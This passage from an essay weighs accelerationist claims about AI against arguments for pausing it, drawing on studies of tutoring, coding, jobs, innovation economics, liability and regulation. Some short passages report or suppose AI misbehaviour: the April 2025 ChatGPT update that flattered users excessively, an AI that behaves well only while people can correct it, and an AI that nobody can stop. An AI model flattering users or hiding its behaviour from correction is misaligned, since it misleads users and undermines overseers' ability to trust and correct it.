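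Development probably matters more in drug discovery, at least at the start. AI can propose molecules for chemists to test, a better model may propose better ones, and some drugs designed with AI have reached trials in patients. But most drugs that enter trials fail, and the trials take years, partly because diseases take time to respond and side effects take time to appear. A model that only speeds up the search for molecules shortens the early part of the process. One that could predict which drugs will fail in people would save much more time, though researchers would need trial results to find out whether its predictions were any good. (Whether approval rules make the process longer than it needs to be is a separate question.)

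Andreessen also expects AI to prevent deaths from car crashes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published comparisons in which its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo's own staff did much of the analysis, but American regulators require companies to report crashes, so outsiders can check some of the counts. Deaths are harder to compare than injuries because there is only roughly one for every 80 million miles driven on American roads, so a fleet has to cover hundreds of millions of miles before its death count is informative. Driverless cars can only prevent many deaths if they replace a large share of human driving, which requires vehicles, money, permission from cities and passengers who trust them. Better driving software would help extend the service to snow or unfamiliar roads, but a larger chatbot would not obviously help.

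### Tutoring in Nigeria, and who can use AI at all

One-to-one tutoring works well but costs too much for most school systems, so a cheap AI tutor could do a lot of good. The World Bank tested one in June and July 2024 in a six-week after-school English programme at nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*). About half of the eligible students, typically aged 15, volunteered, and those who won a lottery could attend twelve 90-minute sessions. They worked in pairs at a shared computer with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. A teacher gave them an opening prompt and kept them on task but did not teach the lesson.

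Students who won a place scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who lost the lottery, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the school's own end-of-year English exam, which covered much more than the programme did, so they had probably not just learned to answer the researchers' questions. *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025) records that another World Bank team reran the calculations and got the same results.

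De Simone and colleagues equate the gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, a figure that is large partly because students there learn little in an ordinary year. They also predict gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full year of the programme. This assumes that students would keep learning at the same rate for months, which nobody has tested. The trial also can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of up to 18 hours of extra supervised English practice. A fairer test of AI would give the control group the same hours with a workbook or older teaching software. In India, an after-school programme using adaptive software that predates chatbots raised Hindi scores by 0.23 standard deviations and maths scores by 0.37, though this took four and a half months.

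Other trials suggest that how students use a chatbot matters a great deal. In Ghana, an hour a week with an AI maths tutor on a phone improved scores by 0.36 standard deviations. In Türkiye, AI improved students' maths but could harm their learning in the longer run if they relied on it too much. Prompts designed to make it behave like a tutor worked better. The Nigerian teachers used similar prompts, which told the chatbot to help students work things out instead of giving them the answers.

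The Nigerian students used GPT-4, the model that the 2023 letter set as its ceiling, so a pause on the letter's terms would not have taken anything away from them. Their difficulties were internet failures and power cuts, and a more capable model would not have worked without power either. The researchers could choose only schools that had computer labs, and even within those schools, better-off students and those with better grades gained more. Girls also gained more than boys, which made up for their lower starting scores.

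Most AI investment goes to places that already have electricity and computers. Brookings, an American think tank, reports in *How to bridge the global AI divide* that about 75 percent of the world's data-centre capacity under construction in September 2025 was in the United States. Kraus, in *AI risks making global inequality worse*, cites the Atlantic Council's estimate that all 54 African countries together received 0.05 percent of private AI investment in 2024. Nigeria, the most populous of them, had one newly funded AI company. These figures describe who builds AI more than who can use it. Students in Benin City could use Microsoft's chatbot for free, but schools without computers can't use it at all.

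Chinasa Okolo, a researcher on AI policy, objects to the claim that AI will give poorer countries a shortcut to development. In a 2025 paper, Okolo points to harms that these countries already experience, including the exploitation of workers who label training data and algorithms that deepen existing inequalities. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, add that people in poorer countries have little say in how others build and govern AI. They describe a cycle in which gaps in education and infrastructure keep these countries dependent on foreign technology. Accelerationists could fairly reply that a slowdown would not give people in these countries better access to computers. But faster training of frontier models would not either, and it competes for chips and engineers with projects that could.

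### More code, less additional software

AI development has moved fastest in software, and researchers can best follow its effects there because programmers keep a detailed record of their work. Programmers save changes in small bundles called commits, then group these into a pull request for colleagues to check before the new code becomes part of the product. When enough has changed, they publish a new version, called a release.

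*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The company paid for AI tools without limiting anyone's use, so the researchers regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

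AI was responsible for only part of this increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted changes that affected the whole company in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. Developers gained about 12 percent at first and more as they kept using the tools. But the tools weren't assigned at random, and two stricter methods gave increases of about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

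The additional code roughly doubled the number of pull requests each reviewer handled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Only 21 percent received a written comment from a person, down from 39 percent. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to undo, which is reassuring, but this measure can miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain.

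*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a much larger study, examines whether the additional code becomes software that people use. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that work on a task alone. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

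| Stage of the work | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage, U, with human effort, H:

Y = (a·U^ρ + (1 − a)·H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

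Here Y is the stage's output, a is the weight on U, and ρ depends on how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which is close to zero when the inputs are useless without each other. The researchers estimate it at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If the inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, doubling the AI's output raises Y by 21 percent. Even infinite AI output would raise Y by only 26 percent, because somebody still has to decide what to build, check the code and publish it.

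The effect shrinks again when the software reaches the public. New apps have become more common since mid-2025 in three of the four large marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The data don't show which, and they exclude software that companies build for their own use.

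The average effect across all programmers looks smaller still. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which covers 160,000 GitHub developers, estimates that AI writes 29 percent of American programmers' Python functions but has raised code contributions by only 3.6 percent. The 3.6 percent average includes people who use AI little or not at all, so it does not contradict the large effects that Demirer and colleagues found among adopters.

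Software also provides the best evidence here that developing new models, and not just deploying existing ones, brings benefits. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete alone increased commits by about 40 percent. Adding the first kind of agent brought the cumulative increase to 140 percent, and adding the second brought it to 180 percent. Software releases increased by 10 percent with autocomplete and by 30 percent with all three generations. The effects also followed the timing of major model launches. A pause before the agents arrived would therefore have held back real gains. At the company they studied, however, He and colleagues could not confirm the effect of new models, because every new model arrived while developers were also using AI more. When they tested an invented launch date, in a month with no new model, they found an effect as large as those of the real launches.

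An accelerationist can add that the human bottleneck is temporary, since future models may take over the remaining stages too. Automated review at He's company may be an early example. This reply is reasonable, because the equation limits the gains only while people still have to do part of the work. But if better models remove the bottleneck by removing human checks, the benefits depend on how far people can trust the models, which is what pause advocates doubt.

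In some scientific work, such as mathematics, a more capable model can produce results almost directly, because a proof needs no patients, factories or customers. Somebody still has to check the proof, unless its author writes it in a formal language such as Lean, which lets a computer verify each step. Even then, a mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Proofs are therefore good evidence that AI development can speed up science where results can be checked quickly, but much weaker evidence that it can do so in medicine, where checking can take years.

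### Profits and young workers

Companies outside software have seen a similar gap between what AI does for individuals and what it does for the organisation. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. Of those who use AI at work, 80 percent said it had made them more productive. But only 37 percent of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of AI-using organisations that were rolling it out widely, rather than experimenting, rose from 38 to 44 percent.

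These are opinions, and many came from senior executives who may want their investments to look wise. People also judge their own productivity badly. In one field study, experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with AI. Profits are an imperfect measure of benefit too, because competition can pass the gains on to customers as lower prices, which is how Andreessen expects technology to spread its benefits. Flat profits alone therefore don't prove that AI has failed to help.

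About 6 percent of respondents worked at organisations that attributed at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant. According to Tinkoff and colleagues, these organisations tend to redesign their work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines. McKinsey sells advice on this kind of redesign, but the finding fits the history of electric motors in factories. It suggests that most companies could gain a good deal from the models they already have. About a fifth of respondents said that operating costs were limiting their use of AI, and cheaper models would help them. Development would bring some of those savings, though making an existing level of ability cheaper is a different aim from building the most capable model.

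Rapid deployment may benefit some people and harm others. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026, and found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in their sample had grown by about 6 percent overall since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI. These findings agree with Andreessen, who rejects the fear that AI will take everyone's jobs.

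Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. In the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, their employment fell by about 11 percent, while in the rest it rose by about 10 percent. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with their employment elsewhere. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among older workers. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already had, and the declines were largest where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

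Critics objected as soon as the first version of the study appeared in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they are only describing the gap and do not claim that AI caused it. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already followed somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. But the gap has kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology companies. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, in a brief on AI and jobs, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain. AI is a plausible cause of at least part of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

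If AI is a cause, faster deployment will probably widen the gap unless employers change how they train people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace the textbook knowledge young graduates bring, while making the practical knowledge of experienced staff more valuable. People usually gain that practical knowledge in junior jobs. A company that stops hiring juniors saves money now but may be short of experienced staff in ten years, unless AI can also do their work by then.

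In *Acceleration is not a strategy*, a report for the British think tank IPPR, Jung (2026) accepts that AI will transform the economy but argues that the industry's direction is badly out of line with the public interest. On this view, a government that only tries to speed up AI has not made the harder decision about what it wants AI to do.

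## Whether markets steer technology well

Jung's complaint about the direction of the AI industry contradicts premise 2, that markets steer technology well. Andreessen defends the premise with Hayek's argument about knowledge and Nordhaus's estimate of who benefits from inventions.

### Prices and scattered knowledge

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked how a society can use its resources well when each person knows only a small part of what matters. He accepted that well-chosen experts might hold the best scientific knowledge. But much of the relevant knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty. Officials lose such knowledge when they turn it into statistics, because they have to count different things as if they were the same.

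Hayek thought prices solve the problem. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone discovers a new use for tin. The price of tin rises, so people use less of it or switch to substitutes, whose prices then change too. Hardly any of these people need to know why tin has become scarce, and nobody has to give an order. Hayek claimed only that people move in the right direction, not that the result is perfect.

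Prices also influence what people invent. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) gives an example from the American Civil War, when a Union blockade of the South cut off Britain's main supply of cotton. British spinning machines could not handle the Indian varieties that replaced it. Inventors quickly developed many new spinning technologies, while patents for weaving, which had no such problem, did not increase.

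This is a good argument against a ministry that decides which hospitals and schools should use which AI model, but a weaker one against a rule about one specific danger. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is mostly a scientific question, the kind Hayek was willing to leave to experts. Andreessen goes further than Hayek when he writes that the centre "knows nothing". Still, regulators often have to ask AI companies what their models can do, so part of Hayek's problem remains.

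Prices also can't convey a cost that nobody has to pay. Tin becomes more expensive when it is scarce because somebody owns it, but nobody owned the ozone layer, so CFCs did not become more expensive as they destroyed it. Hayek acknowledged this problem in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he wrote that prices can't deal with factory smoke and noise, and that society has to find some substitute for prices in such cases.

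### Who keeps the value of an invention

Profit drives what Andreessen calls the techno-capital machine. High prices attract entrepreneurs who look for a cheaper way to make a product, and the successful ones earn money that they and their investors can put into the next invention. Competition then passes most of the gains on to the public. Andreessen relies on Nordhaus's estimate when he calls innovation in a market "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

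Nordhaus published the estimate in 2004, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. Schumpeterian profits are the profits a company earns from innovation, beyond the normal return on its investment. When a company learns to produce more from the same inputs, it can keep the saving as extra profit or pass it on to customers as lower prices. Nordhaus used data on productivity and profits in American business since the Second World War to estimate how companies and customers split the gains. According to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, innovators initially keep about 7 percent of the gains, and that share shrinks by about 20 percent a year as competitors catch up.

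A simplified calculation shows how these figures lead to 2.2 percent. Suppose an invention benefits society by the same amount every year, and r is the rate at which people discount future benefits. The innovator's share of the total value is

0.07 × r / (r + 0.20)

At a discount rate of 9 percent, this comes to about 2.2 percent. At 5 percent it would be 1.4 percent, because the later years, when the innovator keeps almost nothing, count for more.

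Nordhaus partly wanted to know whether dot-com share prices made sense. He calculated that the roughly $6 trillion technology companies gained in value between 1995 and 2000 would be justified if they could keep 90 percent of the benefits of a large jump in productivity. Keeping 2.2 percent would justify a gain of only about $150 billion.

Suppose an invention is worth $100 billion to society. At Nordhaus's ratio, the inventor keeps $2.2 billion. If developing it costs $3 billion, a company that foresees the loss will not go ahead, even though society would be $97 billion better off. Some inventors go ahead anyway. Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004), a free-market reading of the estimate, mentions Nordhaus's suggestion that they are too optimistic, and Marginal Revolution's *The returns from innovation* (2004) adds that some want fame. But optimism and the desire for fame only partly make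 up for the missing profit, so markets probably invest too little in innovation.

A government could close the $0.8 billion gap in this example by paying the company that amount or by removing rules that add that much to the cost, if such rules exist. Nordhaus's estimate therefore supports subsidy as much as deregulation. Acemoglu calls this underinvestment a central justification for public support of science and corporate research. Andreessen lists basic research among the things market wealth can pay for, but he doesn't mention that the figure he cites is a reason to spend more on it.

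The estimate is also an average across the whole economy. AI companies may keep more than 2.2 percent if they have few competitors, or less if others copy them quickly. It also measures only how sellers and buyers divide the gains, without subtracting harm to anyone else. For leaded petrol, it would include the benefit to drivers but leave out the harm to children who breathed the fumes.

### Harm that no price includes

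An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people not involved in it and isn't reflected in its price. Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion, and its next system has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 trillion in damage, which is a little less than the world economy produces in a year. The company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. The expected harm to society is 1 percent of $100 trillion, or $1 trillion, so the company has a financial reason to worry about only a hundredth of the risk it creates.

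Suppose also that a safety measure would halve the risk and cost $20 billion. It would save society $500 billion on average, but the company only $5 billion, so shareholders would lose money by paying for it. Managers would not have to be reckless or badly informed to reject it. They may have reasons outside the market to be careful, since they and their families would also suffer in a catastrophe.

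Accelerationists can reply that the benefits are externalities too. If the system earns its developer $22 billion, it is worth about $1 trillion to society at Nordhaus's ratio, which is enough to balance the expected harm. If the chance of disaster is 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the expected harm is only $10 billion, and the benefits are a hundred times greater. This is a fair point against a policy that looks only at harm. But large benefits are no reason to skip the $20 billion safety measure, because society could have the benefits and half the risk. And whether the system is worth building at all depends on the probability of disaster, which neither its price nor its profits reveal. (Some accelerationists think the prices of shares and bonds do reveal it.)

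### Liability and insurance

The usual remedy in economics is to make companies pay for the harm they cause. A carbon tax charges them as they pollute, while liability charges them afterwards, when the people harmed sue. A company that expects to pay in full has a reason to take every precaution that is worth its cost to society. This approach fits Hayek's argument because the company can use its own knowledge to choose the precautions. Buterin also prefers liability to fixed rules for AI.

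But liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Japanese law puts no limit on what the operator of a nuclear power station owes for an accident. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the operator, TEPCO, could not pay what it owed, and the state lent it money and took control of it. Unlimited liability had not given TEPCO a reason to worry about losses beyond its own bankruptcy. If AI killed everyone, no court would be left to enforce liability.

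Governments could require AI companies to buy insurance. Insurers charge riskier customers more, which puts a price on risk, and may inspect them. Insurers can easily price the risk of car accidents because they have records of millions of them, but nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes. A single failure could also lead many customers to make claims at once, and no insurer could pay claims of $100 trillion.

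The nuclear industry again shows the limits of private insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American operators buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site and share the cost of a larger accident, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. The law caps their liability at that total, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any damage above it.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed extending liability to catastrophes. When an AI causes a smaller accident, the court would add punitive damages for the much worse accident that could have happened. Suppose the company in the example has a 50 percent chance of causing a smaller accident first. To make the company face the full expected harm of $1 trillion, the court would have to charge it $2 trillion, twice what it is worth. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.01 percent, the charge is $20 billion, which a company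 of that size could pay. The proposal could work for moderate risks, as long as smaller accidents usually come before large ones and courts can estimate the probabilities.

Liability can also discourage inventions that do far more good than harm, because the company pays for all of the harm but keeps only a little of the benefit. In 1986 the United States protected the makers of childhood vaccines from lawsuits over bad reactions. Families can instead get compensation from a fund financed by a small tax on vaccines. Acemoglu cites research by the economist Amy Finkelstein on the 1986 change and two later policies that increased demand for vaccines. She found that clinical trials of the affected vaccines became 2.5 times as likely.

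### What companies choose to invent

Even if companies invested enough in innovation overall, they might invest in the wrong things. Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, thinks markets are the best place to experiment, and he cites evidence that governments often choose badly. Recent Chinese industrial policy, for example, did not make companies more productive. But he also argues that markets favour some technologies over better ones in ways that economists can predict and measure.

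Markets can steer technology badly because of externalities, which make a polluting technology look cheaper than it is. Another reason is the markup, the gap between a product's price and the cost of making one more unit. Companies do more research where markups are high, even if a cheaper product would do more good. Acemoglu finds higher markups on cures than on prevention. His example is the skin cancer drug Yervoy, which extended life by about four months and cost $120,000 for a course of four doses.

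Patents have a similar effect. A patent lasts for a fixed term, and trials of preventive treatments usually take longer, so fewer years of protection remain when the product reaches the market. Research cited by Acemoglu found that companies strongly favour treatments for late-stage cancer over prevention and early treatment. An accelerationist could fairly reply that patent law is government policy, so the market is not solely to blame.

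In Acemoglu's model, an economy can use two competing technologies. Scientists work on whichever is more profitable, and past discoveries can make further discoveries in the same field easier, so a small initial bias can grow. He estimates the strength of these effects from data on patents and medical articles, then adds estimates of externalities and markups. The table compares the best mix of technologies for society with the mix that markets produce.

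| Area | Ratio of technologies | Source of the bias | Best ratio, as a share of the market's ratio | Loss of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Automation to tools that help workers | Losses to workers who lose good jobs | 82% | About 1% of consumption |
| Health care | Cures to prevention | Markups of 170% on cures and 46% on prevention | 43–45% | 5–6% of health-care consumption |
| Cars | Fossil-fuel to cleaner engines | Climate damage within the United States | 44–57% | 2–3% of consumption |

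If the calculation for cars includes climate damage in the rest of the world, the best ratio is close to zero, which means companies should do hardly any research on fossil-fuel engines.

Acemoglu urges caution about these results, which depend heavily on his choices. For automation, other methods and assumptions give figures from 34 to 91 percent. For health care, he had no detailed data on research into cures and prevention, so he used articles on 279 diseases to estimate how research responds to demand. The table is better evidence that markets can favour the wrong technologies than of how much they do so.

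Acemoglu also suspects a bias in AI research, though he did not measure it. Many AI researchers most admire systems that match humans at a task, so they may put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into helping them. This is plausible, but an outsider can't easily tell a fashion among researchers from a good judgement about which ideas will work. Acemoglu concentrates on externalities and markups because a government can correct for those without having to tell the two apart. A carbon tax raises the price of pollution and leaves companies to find the best alternative. Car companies have responded to higher fuel prices by filing more patents for clean technology and fewer for dirty technology.

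### Diseases of the poor and public research

Markets respond to what people can pay, which may have little to do with how much they need something. This matters for premise 1 as well, since disease and poverty are the problems that accelerationists most want technology to solve. Acemoglu cites an estimate that when the market for a type of drug grows by 1 percent, the number of new drugs of that type grows by about 4 percent. This works well for patients in rich countries but badly for people with diseases that are common only among the poor. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi) says that tropical diseases of this kind very rarely attract private research unless public or charitable money comes first.

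DNDi is a non-profit that raises such money, so it has an interest in saying this, but one of its drugs is a good example. Fexinidazole treats sleeping sickness, a disease in parts of Africa that is usually fatal if untreated. A German company discovered the compound and abandoned it in the 1980s. DNDi rediscovered it two decades later and developed it with the drug company Sanofi, and European regulators endorsed it in 2018. The main obstacle to developing it had been the lack of customers who could pay.

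The same thing happens in farming. Plant breeders mostly develop crops that resist the pests of rich countries, and these crops do less well where the pests are different. Acemoglu reports an estimate that world farm output could be about 58 percent higher if innovation were better suited to conditions in poorer countries.

Public funding does not solve the problem automatically. James Evans, Jae-Mahn Shim and John Ioannidis compared the healthy years people lose to each of 111 conditions with the number of articles about it. UChicago News' *Analysis finds less research attention given to diseases of the poor* reports that they expected at least a weak connection but found that conditions with a larger worldwide burden received slightly less attention. Evans explained that countries pay for research on their own people's diseases, and rich countries do most of the research. Voters in rich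 countries can neglect the poor just as companies do. Research has become about twice as responsive to each country's own disease burden since 1990, but scientists still study newborn deaths, malnutrition and many infections too little.

Even so, research on neglected diseases would be much smaller without governments. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) reports that governments provided 63 percent of the funding in 2023, the lowest share on record. Governments can also use the profit motive instead of replacing it. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to help buy pneumonia vaccines for poor countries. The money went only to companies that supplied suitable vaccines. Such a commitment creates the missing market, and companies still compete to supply it.

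Public research contributed a good deal to AI. Geoffrey Hinton and others used Canadian public money to work on neural networks, the basis of today's AI, when most companies saw little use for them. Companies later made the technology far more powerful, but they started from ideas that the private sector had not been willing to fund.

### Whether competition would make AI safer

Supporters of e/acc apply premise 2 to safety, arguing that many AIs competing in a market will be better aligned than a few under central control. Customers don't want an AI that ignores their instructions, so developers have to make it reliable to sell it. Different AIs can also catch each other's mistakes, and nobody gains the power of controlling the only one. The worry about power is reasonable even for someone who doubts the rest, since a government or company with the only superintelligence would be very hard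 to resist.

Competition punishes faults that customers can see. A lawyer who finds that a chatbot invents court cases will probably try another chatbot. But customers can't see what an AI would do in a situation that has never come up. Pause advocates worry about an AI that behaves well only while people can correct it. A developer that prevented this would have a safer product, but customers couldn't tell, so they would have little reason to pay more for it.

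Customers can reward the wrong behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. The company later explained that it had given users' thumbs-up ratings more weight in training, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Users complained in public, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The market helped to cause the fault and to correct it, and the correction was quick because the flattery was obvious.

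What buyers want may also be bad for other people. A heavy car protects the people inside it but is more dangerous to anyone it hits, and competition produces heavier cars if buyers want them. In the same way, a criminal would prefer an AI that helps with any request, and such an AI can be perfectly aligned with its customer and still harm other people.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, find e/acc's faith in markets more worrying than its faith in technology. They argue that competition, profit and speed push AI development away from safety. They belong to the post-growth school of economics, which holds that rich countries should stop pursuing economic growth, and they would manage AI as a shared resource with limits on its use of materials and energy. Their point about incentives fits the example of the $1 trillion company.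 But ending growth wouldn't necessarily make AI safe. The Soviet Union had little private profit, and its planners still drained most of the Aral Sea, as Andreessen points out. O'Neill and colleagues also argue that AI trained in an economy devoted to growth would learn to pursue growth as a goal. That is doubtful, because developers train AI on text and on ratings of its answers, which have little to do with a country's economic output.

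More competitors can also mean more chances for a disaster. Suppose each developer has an independent 1 percent chance of building an AI that nobody can stop. With five developers, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 percent. With fifty, it is about 40 percent. If other AIs could stop the dangerous one, more developers would also mean more defenders, and the risk might fall. The e/acc argument therefore depends on defence being at least as strong as attack, and Buterin thinks people will have to work to make it so.

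The present market also has fewer independent competitors than the argument assumes. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that in mid-2025 Anthropic supplied 32 percent of the language-model use that companies pay for through direct connections to a developer's models, OpenAI 25 percent and Google 20 percent. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of all the market shares. The squares of these three shares alone add up to 2,049, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Thousands of products run on these companies' models, so a fault in one model can appear in many products at once.

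Even fewer companies supply AI developers. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia designs most of the ones developers use for AI. Hayek called monopoly a halfway house between central planning and competition that few people like when they see it.

Andreessen claims that markets prevent monopolies, and there is some evidence for this among AI developers. By the same estimates, OpenAI's share fell from about half in 2023 to a quarter in mid-2025. DeepSeek and others publish the weights of their models, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify them. These open-weight models bring the market closer to what e/acc's supporters want. But they make liability harder to use, because a developer can't withdraw a model that other people have already copied, and the person who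 misuses it may be impossible to find or unable to pay.

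## Whether regulation is the main obstacle

Liability works only after someone has suffered harm, and only if somebody can pay for it. Regulation can instead set conditions that a company must meet before it releases a product, and accelerationists blame such conditions for much of what they see as slow progress (premise 3). The premise can refer narrowly to rules on AI itself, or widely to every rule that an invention must satisfy before people can use it, from drug approval to planning permission. Most of the evidence concerns the wide version, because few rules on AI are old enough for their effects to have been measured.

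### Who has to prove what

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, has argued against technology regulation for more than three decades. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) reduces the subject to whether inventors must get permission from officials before they develop and release something new. He thinks they generally should not have to. Experiments should go ahead by default, and people can deal with problems if they appear. Anyone who wants to restrict an invention in advance should have to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm.

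Thierer's favourite example is the internet. Until 1989 its commercial use was illegal, and a 1982 handbook at MIT warned students not to send email for profit over the ARPAnet, the internet's predecessor. Online shops, search engines and social networks followed once the government lifted the restrictions. He argues that nobody in 1982 could have listed these benefits, so nobody could have counted their loss against the ban. But the example is a little awkward for him because the government had also paid for the network.

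Thierer applied the same reasoning to AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), six months before ChatGPT appeared. Winter and Bullock write in *Radical Optionality* that, under this approach, the government would enforce existing laws and help the industry regulate itself through voluntary standards.

Thierer presents the precautionary principle as the opposite rule, under which developers may not release an invention until they prove it will do no harm. That describes only the principle's strong form. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) ranks the many definitions from weak to strong. It puts the 1992 Rio Declaration near the weak end and the Wingspread Declaration, which environmentalists issued at a 1998 meeting, much further toward the strong end.

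| Rule | While the evidence is unclear | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Permissionless innovation | The innovation goes ahead | Opponents must make a compelling case that it will do serious harm |
| Weak precaution (Rio) | Governments may take cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage | Nobody has to prove the harm with full certainty |
| Strong precaution (Wingspread) | Governments take precautions against any threat to health or the environment | The developer must show that the activity is safe |

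Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, thinks the weak form of the precautionary principle is obviously right. People buy smoke alarms without proof that their house will burn down. He rejects the strong form because it gives no guidance. Every choice carries some risk, including the choice to do nothing, so a rule against all risky choices forbids everything. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market, for example, protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with the disease. Sunstein thinks the strong form seems workable only because people focus on only some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they tend to assume nature is safe and new technology is not.

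This is also a serious objection to some arguments for pausing AI. A pause has its own risks, so "better safe than sorry" can't settle the matter. But Sunstein is equally critical of people who demand unambiguous evidence of harm before any regulation, and Thierer comes close to this when he asks for clear evidence of actual, not hypothetical, harm. Thierer also concedes in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) that both principles come in many versions and that there is no shared definition of technological harm.

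Governments rarely follow either rule consistently. When the European Commission adopted the precautionary principle in 2000, it asked officials to examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting, which is much closer to Rio than to Wingspread. Sunstein also doubts that anyone can rank countries by how cautious they are. Europe has been stricter about hormones in beef, for instance, and the United States about mad cow disease. In his reply to Andreessen's manifesto, the economist John Quiggin (2023) similarly notes that most people want proof of safety for new medicines, while hardly anyone wants it for new restaurant menus.

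### The two errors

A regulator can err by approving a harmful product or by holding back a good one. Stricter rules make the first error less likely and the second more likely, unless better evidence reduces both.

The right balance depends on how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that a product is harmful, H the harm it does if so, and B the benefit if it is good. Allowing the product is better on average when

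p < B / (B + H)

If the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, the regulator should allow anything more likely to be good than bad. If the harm is 99 times larger, the regulator should allow only what has a probability of harm, p, below 1 percent. The burden of proof matters when nobody knows p, because a regulator following strong precaution would assume it is too high, while one following permissionless innovation would assume it is low enough.

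Regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because people injured by a drug they approved appear on television, while nobody can name the patients that a rejected drug would have saved. Companies have a reason to take too much risk when they keep the profits and other people bear part of the harm.

### Medicines

Until 1962, American law required drug companies to show only that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of that year also required them to prove that it worked. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, asked whether patients had gained from the change. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with a new active ingredient each year from 1951 to 1962, and an average of 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

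Some fall was intended, since the law was supposed to keep out drugs that did not work. Peltzman therefore compared the money patients saved by not buying useless drugs with the value of the effective drugs they never got. He concluded that the losses were much larger, and that the law's net effect was like a 5 to 10 percent tax on all spending on medicines.

The timing supports him, because the number of new active ingredients had held steady until 1962. But the law may not explain the whole fall. New combinations of existing ingredients were already declining before it passed, and drug research also became less productive in Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked.

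More recent evidence points the same way but does not settle how strict approval should be. *Peltzman Revisited* examines a 2017 change that made it easier to sell generic drugs, the cheap copies that appear after a patent expires. More manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. The paper also finds that fast approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. Those vaccines still went through trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, so this finding supports quicker approval but not the release of untested medicines.

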